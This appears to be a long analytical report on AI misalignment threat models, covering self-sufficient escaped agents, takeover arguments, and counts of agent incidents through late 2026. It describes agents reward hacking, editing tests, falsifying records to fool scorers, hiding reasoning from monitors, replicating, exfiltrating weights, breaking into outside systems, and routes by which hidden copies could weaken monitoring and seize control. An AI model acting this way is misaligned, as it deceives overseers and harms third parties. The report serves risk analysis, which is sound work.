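Qu and colleagues call an AI system a self-sovereign agent if it can pay for and extend its own operation without continuing human involvement. It must have four properties, which the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 met only in part:

| Property | What it requires | The July agents |
|---|---|---|
| Operational independence | Acting without human oversight in real time | Met: nobody directed the attack |
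| Resource autonomy | Getting and spending enough resources to keep going without a sponsor | Not met: they earned nothing and bought no computing power |
| Persistence | Moving or copying itself so that no single party can easily shut it down | Not met: OpenAI could end their runs |
| Adaptive capability | Changing its methods as conditions change | Partly met: they changed methods and targets, but only for days |

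ITWeb compares the July agents against a narrower list, which requires an agent to earn revenue, hold the money in a wallet it controls, buy its own computing power and replicate. The agents did none of these, and somebody else paid for every machine they used. OpenAI still operated the runs and was able to start shutting them down when it noticed.

The July attack is good evidence that agents can cooperate and take over other people's computers, but poor evidence that they can keep running without an operator, because agents with a rich sponsor don't need to earn money to support themselves. The attack did more damage than many self-sovereign agents would, which shows that how much harm agents do is a separate question from whether they can sustain themselves.

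ITWeb argues that only four purchasing decisions, rather than research, now separate such agents from self-sovereign ones. Payment systems for agents, cryptocurrency wallets and rented servers do exist, but Qu and colleagues list harder problems, including small errors that build up over long jobs and attempts at self-improvement that break things the agent could do before. They cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard. Agents have improved a great deal since then, but one that can do a profitable job once still has to find customers, keep its accounts open and stay profitable when others copy its business.

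Qu and colleagues describe a progression from agents that a sponsor pays for to agents that fund themselves, then agents that replicate, and finally agents that also adapt. A self-funding agent can be rich and still easy to stop, because its host can close its account. It becomes hard to stop only once it has copies on several hosts.

### How much harm escaped copies could do

Anthropic rates the potential for catastrophic harm from escape as low compared with most of the other pathways it considers. This claim is strongest for the largest models, which need expensive processors that are scarce outside data centres and closely watched by their owners. An escaped copy would have to spend much of its effort paying for computing power, whereas a rogue copy inside a developer's own systems would have the processors, code and research close at hand.

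Qu and colleagues reply that something rare can still be significant. Early malware and botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, were marginal at first too. The researchers also argue that an agent can survive by doing one narrow kind of work and waiting out unprofitable periods.

The disagreement depends heavily on growth. Qu and colleagues write the condition for persistence as

λ_spawn > λ_takedown,

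where the terms are the rates at which new copies start and existing ones get shut down. Small differences have large effects. Suppose there are ten copies, and each starts a new one every ten days on average. If defenders shut down 8% of copies a day, the number grows by about 2% a day and reaches roughly 14,800 after a year. At $2 an hour each, those copies would use about $260 million of computing a year. If defenders shut down 12% a day instead, the copies will almost certainly have died out by then.

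Air and colleagues give reasons to worry about the takedown rate. A copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make in their experiments, while the median time for a company to detect an intrusion was ten days in a 2024 industry report. Their models moved the weights by several methods and set up each copy differently, so defenders can't look for a single pattern. Large file transfers and busy processors are also normal at companies that use AI. But a growing population is easier to notice than a single copy, and defenders who find one copy can warn others.

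There is also a tradeoff between spreading widely and doing great harm. Models that fit on cheap hardware are less capable, and Anthropic expects replicators on household devices to spread slowly. If a million TV boxes each wasted $5 of electricity, their owners would lose $5 million in total, but hardly any would notice or complain. A frontier model could do far more harm per copy but can run in far fewer places. This tradeoff weakens as small models improve, and Anthropic warns that replicators on household devices could also target data centre processors.

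Human help could also make escaped copies more dangerous. Agents can already hire people for physical jobs through some platforms, and Qu and colleagues worry that an agent could recruit contractors for crimes such as drug distribution. Criminals or governments might offer help without being asked, because a model without safeguards would be useful to them. Air and colleagues think both have reason to deploy self-replicating agents deliberately, and even fairly poor groups could afford the hardware.

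But help of this kind makes the copies less independent. Contractors want payment and can inform the police. A criminal group that runs the copies on its own servers becomes their operator, and the police can search its premises and arrest its members. A government that did the same could give the copies far more computing power and protect them from any court. The most harmful escaped copies might therefore be the ones that soon found a new operator, and that operator would have little reason to stop them to protect anyone else.

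## Global takeover

In a global takeover, AI systems gain control of the world and people cannot take it back. Escaped copies of a model could attempt this, but so could models that never leave their developer's computers, if people relied on them heavily enough. No takeover has happened, so the case for worrying about one rests on argument, and incidents support only parts of that argument.

### The argument in four premises

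1. Developers build AI systems that can make and carry out plans in the real world, and that outperform the best people at some important tasks.
2. Some of these systems have aims that conflict with human control.
3. Those systems find the means to gain power over people.
4. People fail to correct or stop them in time.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. A very capable system that accepts correction does not threaten human control, and a hostile system that can't get money, computers or weapons can do only limited damage.

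The best-known version is Joseph Carlsmith's, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* It has six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. Five of them correspond roughly to the four above:

| Premise | Carlsmith's version | What observation can show |
|---|---|---|
| Capable systems | Systems that plan and understand the uses of power will be possible and affordable, and there will be strong incentives to build them | What systems can do, and how much developers spend on them |
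| Conflicting aims | It will be much harder to build such systems without unintended power-seeking than to build ones that have it but still look attractive to deploy | How systems behave, but not directly what they want |
| Means to gain power | Some deployed systems will seek power with very harmful results, such as more than $1 trillion of damage | Separate skills, such as breaking into computers |
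| Failure to correct | This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Whether people can correct today's systems |

Carlsmith's sixth premise is that such a loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. This is partly a judgement about what makes a future worth having, so no experiment could settle it.

Carlsmith gave each premise a probability and multiplied them to get about 5% by 2070. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a collection of summaries by AI safety researchers, notes that he would add a couple of percentage points because a catastrophe could also happen in ways that break one of his assumptions. It also suggests that splitting an argument into many premises may lower the final estimate, since people rarely call anything certain. For example, six premises at 90% each give the conclusion a probability of 53%.

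The step from the first premise to the second is the most disputed. Carlsmith relies on the idea that power helps with almost any aim, so a system that already plans how to pursue a wrong aim should by default seek power too. One objection in the review is that he says little about whether capable systems will seek power by default. The lift agent that recorded imaginary inspections was misaligned, but controlling a government would not obviously have helped it achieve its aim.

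Other researchers have tried to explain how training could produce such aims. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra described a scenario in which a company races to train one model on a very wide range of tasks, using human feedback and only the most obvious precautions. The model learns that it scores best by working out what its evaluators want to see. It behaves well while people are in control, but has less reason to once many copies of it are doing much of the world's research. In Richard Ngo's version, training rewards some habits across many tasks, including obedience but also sounding persuasive and gathering resources. People can train away the bad habits only while they can still detect them.

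Paul Christiano's version focuses on the fourth premise. He expects warnings, such as an AI-run company that steals the money it manages, but thinks people may by then depend too much on AI systems to switch them off. In his scenario, one system's harmful act during a later crisis sets off failures in others, and people never regain control.

### What the evidence can and cannot reach

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates claims about when capable systems will arrive from claims about misalignment and about power-seeking. This is useful because evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence for the whole argument.

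Carlsmith's first premise, that the relevant systems would be possible and affordable, looks much stronger than it did in 2022. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, made with an unreleased version of Claude. Carlsmith had given the premise a 65% chance. Raising that to 100% would increase his overall estimate from 5% to about 7.7%, so progress in mathematics adds less than three percentage points unless it also changes the other premises.

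A model's behavior is less direct evidence of its aims, because a model that behaves well may have noticed that it is being tested. Researchers can measure the skills in the third premise one at a time, as they did with self-replication, but they can't run a test in which a model actually seizes a country.

The fourth premise is even harder to confirm, because the observation that would confirm it would come too late to be useful. When a developer catches and corrects a model, this shows that people can correct models of that ability. Carlsmith argues that correcting a system after deployment seems to require people to have at least as much power as the system does, and success with a weak model is little evidence that people could correct a strong one.

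### The operator as one victim among eight billion

Takeover fits oddly into a classification by who bears the harm, because it eventually harms everyone, including the developer's owners, its staff and their families. The developer may well be harmed first, because it loses control of its own systems. The operator's own loss (L_o) is therefore larger than any loss from a scandal or lawsuit. The share of other people's losses that it pays (a) is zero, because no court would be left to hold it liable.

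By a rough calculation, the operator would bear about 0.02% of the harm. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* put the expected value of Anthropic's stock market listing above $2 trillion, so the calculation uses $2 trillion for a company that could lose everything. It assumes that the world's wealth is $500 trillion and values 8 billion lives at $1 million each, which adds $8,000 trillion.

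| What is lost | Total loss | Company's share |
|---|---|---|
| World wealth | $500 trillion | 0.4% |
| World wealth and all lives | $8,500 trillion | 0.024% |

If the company expects to earn $20 billion from a new model, stopping is in its own interest only when the chance of a takeover is above 1%. If the $20 billion were the only benefit to anybody, stopping would be in the general interest at any chance above about 1 in 425,000. The dangerous valley lies between these limits, and the upper limit is 4,250 times the lower one, compared with ten times in the earlier example. At a risk of 0.1%, the company carries on because its expected loss is $2 billion, less than the $20 billion it expects to earn, while the expected loss to the world is $8.5 trillion.

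The valley narrows if the model also benefits other people. If the model were worth $2 trillion to the world, stopping would be in the general interest only above about 0.024%, and the upper edge would be about 42 times the lower one. On the other hand, $1 million is a low value for a life, and the calculation leaves out everyone not yet born.

However, individual people make these decisions for companies. If a company goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose only what they invested, but nothing would limit their losses in a takeover. A chief executive who cared strongly about staying alive might stop at a lower level of risk than the company's finances would justify. Employees might too, since their gain from one more model may be just a bonus.

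### Why an operator may still go on

In this example, a company that believed the risk was 10% would stop out of self-interest alone, because its expected loss would be $200 billion. Some people in the industry think the risk is that high. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), a researcher puts it above 10% within the next decade and adds that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

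But that figure covers the whole industry over ten years, while an operator decides about one model at a time and may also believe that its own model is safer than average. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That promise helps only if the company learns this in time, and the fourth premise casts doubt on whether it would.

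Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that Anthropic's prospectus for its listing discloses "existential risks to humanity" to investors as a risk factor. This warning may protect the company against shareholder complaints, but it does not protect people who own no shares.

Even an operator that takes the risk seriously has less reason to stop if it expects its rivals to continue. For example, ten companies might each add 0.1 percentage points to a total risk of 1% and expect to earn $20 billion. A company that stopped would give up that $20 billion to avoid only $2 billion of expected loss to itself, so all ten continue. Together they expect to gain $200 billion, while the expected loss to the world is $85 trillion.

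Anthropic has used a similar argument about pauses. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) quotes the company's view that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider discussion that is missing. Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, describes a similar dilemma for individual safety researchers. He wrote that they feel they must either stop and let less conscientious people replace them, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, 2026).

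Amodei goes further, calling a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also thinks Anthropic lowers the total risk by setting practices that other companies copy to attract staff and customers. Anthropic's argument about leaks rested on a similar belief, which would justify continuing at almost any level of risk. Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic lowers or raises the total risk. Any company can also believe it lowers the risk because it is more careful than the rest, but this can't be true of all of them.

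The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that treats the problem as a race between two players. It has four inputs: the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Depending on these, both players pause, both race, both want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the other races to catch up. In the last case, the trailing player stops racing if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if it gets fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous incidents with a rival may be more useful than trying to slow it down. But the model has only two players, and an agreement among many companies would be harder to keep.

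### Cotra's "more than 50% of the way"

In late August Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack on Hugging Face, wrote that the attack felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Her starting point was the reward hacking known six months earlier, in which one agent typically edited its own tests or opened an answer file. The July attack involved far more agents, which cooperated better, had more ambitious misaligned aims and went to greater lengths to deceive.

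Cotra argues that another jump of this kind could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She thinks the best agents will probably be able to do this within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. The hidden copies could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could control how later models were built. If governments and armed forces depended on those models by then, the group could take power by force.

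The six-month forecast is for the ability to take the first step, not for a takeover, and there is no public evidence that even the first step has happened. "Halfway" describes how agents are inclined to behave, and nobody has a scale for this with takeover as its endpoint. Two data points six months apart can't show that the next jump will be as large, and the later steps may be much harder than the earlier ones.

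Cotra's inference is strongest for concealment. The July agents tampered with their records to fool an automated scorer, and people read the same records, so agents that wanted to deceive people would already have had some of the necessary skills.

It is weaker on motive. The July agents wanted to pass a test, but a hidden group that lasts for months needs an aim that outlasts the task. Some agents were willing to sacrifice their own runs, which shows a worrying degree of cooperation but hardly a determination to survive. This could change if, as Ngo expects, developers train models on longer and longer jobs, which would favour longer-lasting aims.

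Cotra also says she got several basic facts wrong before the investigation. She had expected a handful of agents that had escaped separately to steal answers, but found more than a thousand working together. Her surprise is a good reason to think that outsiders underestimated the July agents, but it is weaker evidence of how far AI still is from a global takeover.

### Amodei's botnet

In September, Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the July agents but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks capability is rising faster because AI now helps to build its successors.

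The forecast covers March to September 2027, so it is too early to call it wrong. Some security experts find a weaker version plausible. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel points out that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

Others object that the internet consists of many different networks and technologies, with no single point from which to take it over. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, adds that an ordinary botnet costs little to run, whereas AI agents need models and computing power. He sees this as a constraint on the agents, because a company that sells access to a model can cut them off, and attackers who run an open model have to pay for the processors.

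Control over computing may restrain AI agents less than it seems to. At the earlier price of $2 an hour for each processor, a million agents would use about $17.5 billion of computing a year. But if one agent could direct a thousand hijacked devices that run no model themselves, a thousand agents could control a million devices for $17.5 million a year. OpenAI also had such control in July, but it didn't notice the attack until a week after it had ended.

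A larger gap in Amodei's reasoning is that he describes what such a swarm could do without explaining why it would aim for a lasting botnet. Sabin also notes that the July agents ran with some safeguards switched off, so the same misalignment might not appear in ordinary use.

Even if Amodei is right, the result would not be a takeover. Damage of $500 billion would be half the damage in Carlsmith's example of a high-impact event, and 0.1% of the world wealth assumed above. Defenders could rebuild their networks, at great expense. A botnet would matter more if the systems behind it used it to stay out of defenders' reach while they gained power in other ways.

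Fear of this scenario has already led people to suspect it in events that probably had ordinary causes. In November 2026, failures disrupted Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the failures to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router.

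### What laboratory staff told Axios

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, Axios drew on more than two dozen sources. Their two main worries were that training by reward can teach models to get round safeguards for a higher score, and that the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or mislead monitors about it. Some sources said that controlling the models during tests had become difficult or, at times, impossible, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

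This is weaker evidence than a published investigation because the employees are unnamed and outsiders can't examine the tests. People who want training to stop also have more reason to talk to a journalist. But many employees at these companies would lose money if training stopped, which makes their alarm harder to dismiss as self-interest. "Impossible to control" could mean a model that got past a network restriction, or one whose aims its developer couldn't change. Only the second meaning would come close to the fourth premise.

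Hidden reasoning is the most important part of the report, because developers rely on reading a model's reasoning to catch bad behaviour early. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". A model that is able to deceive people would still need a reason to do so. Overseers can catch deception without outwitting the model, just as a bank can catch a fraudster who is cleverer than its auditors because the money is missing. Such checks work less well when the fraudster also keeps the accounts, and a similar problem could arise as developers increasingly use models to monitor other models.

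Some employees want to keep the strongest models for internal use. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model it called "Model 2". Keeping a model internal protects customers and makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but it does little against the route Cotra describes, which begins inside the developer. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

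The developers have also shown that they can still correct their systems. The Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk reports in *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) that OpenAI's autumn pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered both the training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI now requires such models to be trained in environments cut off from the internet. The Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ reports in *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026) that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to make it safer. These decisions are evidence against the fourth premise for the models of 2026. But OpenAI's pause came two months after the July attack, so its first round of corrections had not been enough.

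### Institutions as a brake

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that how quickly people and organisations change will determine the pace of its effects. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly, but clinical trials still take years. They criticise the belief that superintelligence would remove such obstacles, and point out that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share this belief with its chief executives.

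They are also cautious about AI that improves itself. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and progress on those has been fast. When they had agents write research papers on open-ended questions, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. A takeover would be a very open-ended task, with no scorer to measure whether a plan was working. But the gap between easily checked and open-ended tasks may be closing, since the July agents managed several days of open-ended work on how to cheat.

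Slow adoption of AI by institutions would mainly delay the last part of Cotra's sequence. If armies and ministries take ten years to hand important decisions to AI, a rogue group inside a developer has much less to seize. The early part depends on AI companies, which adopt their own models far faster than hospitals or ministries do. Slow adoption is also a weaker obstacle to an agent that can break into systems without anyone's permission.

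In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) predicted that major economic and social effects would take decades and that people would remain in control. They presented this as the median outcome and did not attach probabilities to it, so their forecast is compatible with a 5% chance of takeover. They disagree more sharply with Carlsmith over policy. They warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

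Kapoor and colleagues would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. When people disagree about the risk, resilience has an advantage over better alignment because backups and spare capacity are also useful after ordinary software failures. Resilience would help against a botnet, but much less against systems that already controlled the people and equipment needed for the recovery.

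### Steps that agents have and have not taken

An act counts as a step towards takeover if it would make it easier for the agent to take control later, whatever the agent wanted at the time. Agents have taken several such steps, mostly in tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute listed 19 unauthorised actions during its cyber tests, including attempts to create false identities online and to put malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the 19 actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

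| Step | Public evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cooperating in large numbers without permission | Seen in July |
| Gaining control of the developer's own computers | Seen in July, until OpenAI detected it |
| Falsifying records of their own actions | Seen in July, as small tests |
| Creating false identities and planting malicious code | Attempted in tests |
| Hiding their reasoning from monitors | Reported by unnamed staff |
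| Keeping a hidden group running after the developer searches for it | Not seen |
| Bringing newer models into such a group | Not seen |
| Pursuing lasting power after a task has ended | Not seen |
| Controlling an army, a government or a major industry | Not seen |
| Defeating a determined attempt to shut them down | Not seen |

There is no known case of AI agents forming a secret group, but this is only modest reassurance because agents that were good at hiding would leave little trace of one. The absence of AI control over an army is strong evidence that no takeover is near completion, because such control would be hard to miss.

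The pursuit of power after a task has ended would change the argument more than any other step that people could still observe in time. All the July behaviour can be explained as an extreme effort to pass a test. If OpenAI had ended the test and found agents still recruiting others and hiding from its staff weeks later, that explanation would fail, and Carlsmith's claim that misaligned systems seek power by default would have its first good example outside a simulation.

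## Which kinds of harm the evidence makes likelier

AI agents have deleted databases many times, but nobody has seen an AI takeover. This doesn't settle which harm is likelier, because people may use "likelier" to mean how often a harm happens, the chance that it happens at least once in a given period, or its expected loss, which depends on both its chance and its size.

### Frequency, chance and expected cost

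The figures in this table are invented and cover one year across all operators.

| Harm | Average number | Chance of at least one | Loss each time | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes its operator's data | 1,000 | Nearly 100% | $50,000 | $50 million |
| An agent breaks into one outside company | 3 | 95% | $30 million | $90 million |
| A flaw shared by all copies of a model leads them into 500 outside companies | 50 companies | 10% | $400,000 per company | $20 million |
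| A catastrophe harms everyone | 0.001 | 0.1% | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

On average, the shared flaw leads to breaches at far more companies than the single break-ins do, but it is much less likely to cause any harm in a given year. This matters for AI because thousands of copies of a model can fail in the same way at the same time.

Deletions are the most frequent harm in the table, but the catastrophe's expected cost is six times that of the other three harms combined. This assumes the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If the chance is one in 100,000, its expected cost falls to $10 million, the lowest in the table. If the chance is one in 20,000, its expected cost equals that of the deletions.

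We can't tell from a short record whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe is low or high. Even if it were 20%, there would be a 64% chance of getting through two years without one. We can therefore learn a good deal from incident counts about how often common harms occur, but very little about catastrophes, which may contribute most to the expected harm.

### What the counts contain

Cyera, a company that sells data security, collected 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. It used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and group them, then checked the results by hand. It judged 344 cases relevant to companies. In 188 of these, an AI system harmed a company's own live systems with no attacker involved. Cyera lists 137 cases of real-world damage, and in 65 of those an agent deleted data or code.

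These figures are rough. Cyera's main categories contain 59, 22 and 137 cases, which add up to 218, not 188, so it either put some cases in two categories or made a mistake. The report's text gives 65 deletions and 19 financial losses, but its chart gives 69 and 10. In another version of the report, Cyera describes all 344 cases as damage by agents.

Some of the cases also seem weak. In one, an agent moved about $1,446 in cryptocurrency without permission, but only between the same user's two wallets. In another, a Sears customer service system exposed 3.7 million records through a publicly accessible database, which sounds more like an ordinary security lapse than an agent's decision.

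The bigger problem is that Cyera looked for harm to companies' own systems, so its 188 cases can't show that agents harm operators more often than outsiders. Even among these cases, some of the losses fell on other people, such as passengers stranded when robotaxis stopped.

Cyera found 27 cases between January and November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. It attributes the rise to the freedom that companies gave their agents rather than to smarter models. This explanation is plausible, but companies were also running more agents, and journalists may have become more interested in them. Either change would raise the count even if each agent were no more dangerous than before.

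Surveys produce much higher figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Unchecked AI Agents Cause Cybersecurity Incidents at Two Thirds of Firms* covers research by the Cloud Security Alliance and Token Security, a security vendor, in which two thirds of organisations had suffered a security incident related to AI agents in the past year. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) reports that those firms said this had affected their business or their customers. Because the figure combines the two, it can't be used to separate harm to operators from harm to third parties.

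A survey like this measures how many firms had at least one incident, not how many incidents there were, so a fairly low incident rate per agent can still affect most firms. If each firm runs 100 agents, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, about 63% of firms will have at least one.

Public databases list surveys and company reports alongside individual events. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), is about a survey by SailPoint, another security vendor, in which 80% of companies using agents said they had seen unexpected behaviour. Another, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about a report by Anthropic. According to the entry's AI-generated summary,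 Anthropic is withholding Model 2 because of safety concerns, but Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory models it never intended to release.

Cyera took cases from the OECD's trackers and the AI Incident Database, so adding these counts together would include many events twice.

Developers have better records of their own agents but don't publish all of them. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times and made only 27 cases public, the company left about two thirds of its known cases unpublished. International Business Times UK points out that this doesn't mean 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegation. The complaint mentions OpenAI's own research systems as well as outside organisations, such as the Wikimedia Foundation and the software repository RubyGems, so the total covers more than one group bearing the harm.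 It probably also overlaps with the notices OpenAI sent to more than 100 organisations, since one incident can lead to several notices.

According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of METR's pilot study, METR analysed 44 cases of misalignment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR also found that agents had cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks. Cheating is evidently far more common than the kinds of incident that would get into a public database.

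### From counts to rates

Calculating the rate of a harm requires knowing how many times it could have happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) includes both the count and the number of opportunities for break-ins. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three break-ins at outside organisations, or about one per 47,000 transcripts.

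That search missed some transcripts, which included a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from a much wider range of work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found the same four break-ins, about one for every 120 million transcripts, and nothing else as severe.

AISI found a far higher rate when it tested Mythos 5 and other models. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times and deliberately gave the models internet access. In ten of those runs, or about 8%, a model acted against real targets on its own initiative, according to a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

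The highest of these rates is nearly ten million times the lowest. Counting any action against a real target is a looser standard than counting only break-ins, but most of the difference probably comes from what the models were doing. Few of the 481 million transcripts can have involved a model with both a reason to hack and a working connection. The rate for a typical customer could be anywhere in this range, depending on the task.

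### How far each threat model has got

Counts leave out threat models that nobody has seen in practice. The table includes these and gives the furthest stage AI systems are known to have reached by early December 2026. "For real" means on real systems with real losses, even if the agent was taking a test.

| Threat model | Furthest stage | First bearer | Final bearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying the operator's data | Completed for real | Operator | Operator and its customers |
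| Breaking an instruction to finish a job | Completed for real | Operator | Usually the operator |
| Taking credentials or computing power | Completed for real | Usually the operator | Usually the operator |
| Breaking into another organisation | Completed for real, by agents in training or testing | Third party | Third party and operator |
| Filling public websites with messages | Completed for real | Third party | Third party |
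| Scandal over harm to others | Completed for real; lawsuits undecided | Whoever the AI harmed | Operator |
| Putting malicious code into shared software | Attempted on a real project | The project | Anyone who installs the software |
| Sabotaging safety research | Completed in simulations | Developer | Everyone |
| Autonomous replication | Completed in tests, on instruction | Owners of the computers | Third parties |
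| Self-exfiltration of secret weights | Attempted in tests | Developer | Third parties, possibly everyone |
| Lasting rogue internal deployment | Only argued for | Developer | Everyone |
| Undermining government decisions | Only argued for | Government | The public |
| Global takeover | Only argued for | Developer | Everyone |

The simulated sabotage includes the altered training run that Lynch and colleagues staged. In both this simulation and the escape attempts, researchers had arranged conditions likely to provoke the behaviour, so these rows are weaker evidence of how often it occurs than the real cases are.

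A harm that has only been argued for can still be fairly close to happening. According to URIBurner's summary, METR thought that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not to make it hard to remove.

A threat model can also move to a different row quickly. The earliest break-in Anthropic found dates from January 2026, and by the autumn four developers had reported cases.

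The table partly reflects how long each harm takes. An agent can delete a database in seconds, but sabotage of safety research may take years to do its worst damage. If a model had sabotaged an experiment in 2026 and the resulting disaster would not happen until 2029, the table would look the same today. The lack of completed cases is therefore better evidence against fast harms than against slow ones.

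### Losses that stay out of the record

When a firm's own agent deletes the firm's files, the firm often has little reason to tell anyone. PocketOS's loss became public because its founder wrote about it. A company that discovers an unknown intruder has more reason to disclose it, as Hugging Face did, because its users may need to protect themselves.

Suppose agents cause 1,000 incidents that harm only their operators and 100 that harm third parties. If operators disclose 2% of their incidents and third parties disclose 30% of theirs, the public record will contain 20 cases of harm to operators and 30 of harm to third parties. Third parties will seem to be harmed in 60% of incidents, when the true figure is about 9%.

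This suggests that operators suffer an even larger share of incidents than the headlines imply. But victims can disclose only the harm they know about. OpenAI found many of the affected organisations by searching its own records, and the owner of a small website may never work out where a burst of strange edits came from. The operator may then have the only useful evidence, and disclosing it could lead to lawsuits.

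Outsiders can't easily check how much information an operator is withholding. In a letter to Amodei, US congressman Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not answered his question about how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers, the restricted environments they were meant to work in.

The results also depend on where a company looks. The 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's search came from sources such as its hacking team, tests and training environments. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same partner, but a search concentrated on testing would find mostly test incidents, and it provides little evidence about customers' agents. Nineteen days after publishing the results, Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip was less serious than a break-in, but it shows that some smaller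 cases had not yet been found.

Tests exaggerate some risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that its models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, both when they broke into other organisations and in AISI's test. Customers' agents normally have those safeguards, so they should attack outsiders less often. However, developers will keep testing models this way, and an attack during a test harms its victims as much as one by a customer's agent.

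Whether to count these cases is debatable. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a critic's list that includes a letter from Anthropic to Congress. In it, Anthropic called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals, though it later retreated from that claim. Accepting this description would remove all four break-ins from the count and make Anthropic's models look almost harmless to third parties. Excluding them seems wrong here, because the misconfiguration gave the models a route to real targets but didn't require them to ignore signs that the targets were real.

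The evidence is least complete for skilled sabotage by a model. This is the most serious gap because such sabotage can eventually harm everyone, which makes the potential loss the largest. Cyera admits it almost certainly undercounts harms that leave no trace. Anthropic found the unmonitored agents on its sensitive cluster only because one of them deleted other people's jobs. An agent that quietly changed a research result would not have prompted a complaint.

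### Why Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has made the most detailed public case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, and the risk from its newest models as "low" in August.

Anthropic raised the rating mainly because of AISI's test of Mythos 5. AISI ran the test only in late July, and Anthropic had not yet read the transcripts when it published its report in mid-August. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low". So it raised the rating because it trusted its reasoning less, though it had not found a specific mistake.

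AISI's test concerned harm to third parties, and none of Anthropic's eight pathways starts with such harm. The site ai.rud.is notes that hacking has no chapter in the report even though it drove more of the changes than anything else. A model that attacks strangers' systems would not necessarily sabotage its developer, but Anthropic had reason to doubt how well it could predict either behavior.

Anthropic's argument, as Mowshowitz sets it out, deals with three kinds of misalignment: the kind it already knows about, an unknown "pervasive" kind that would appear in many situations, and an unknown "context-dependent" kind that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind,

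expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic doesn't give figures for these terms. The ones below are invented, but their relative sizes roughly follow its claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 100% | $50 million | 20% | $10 million |
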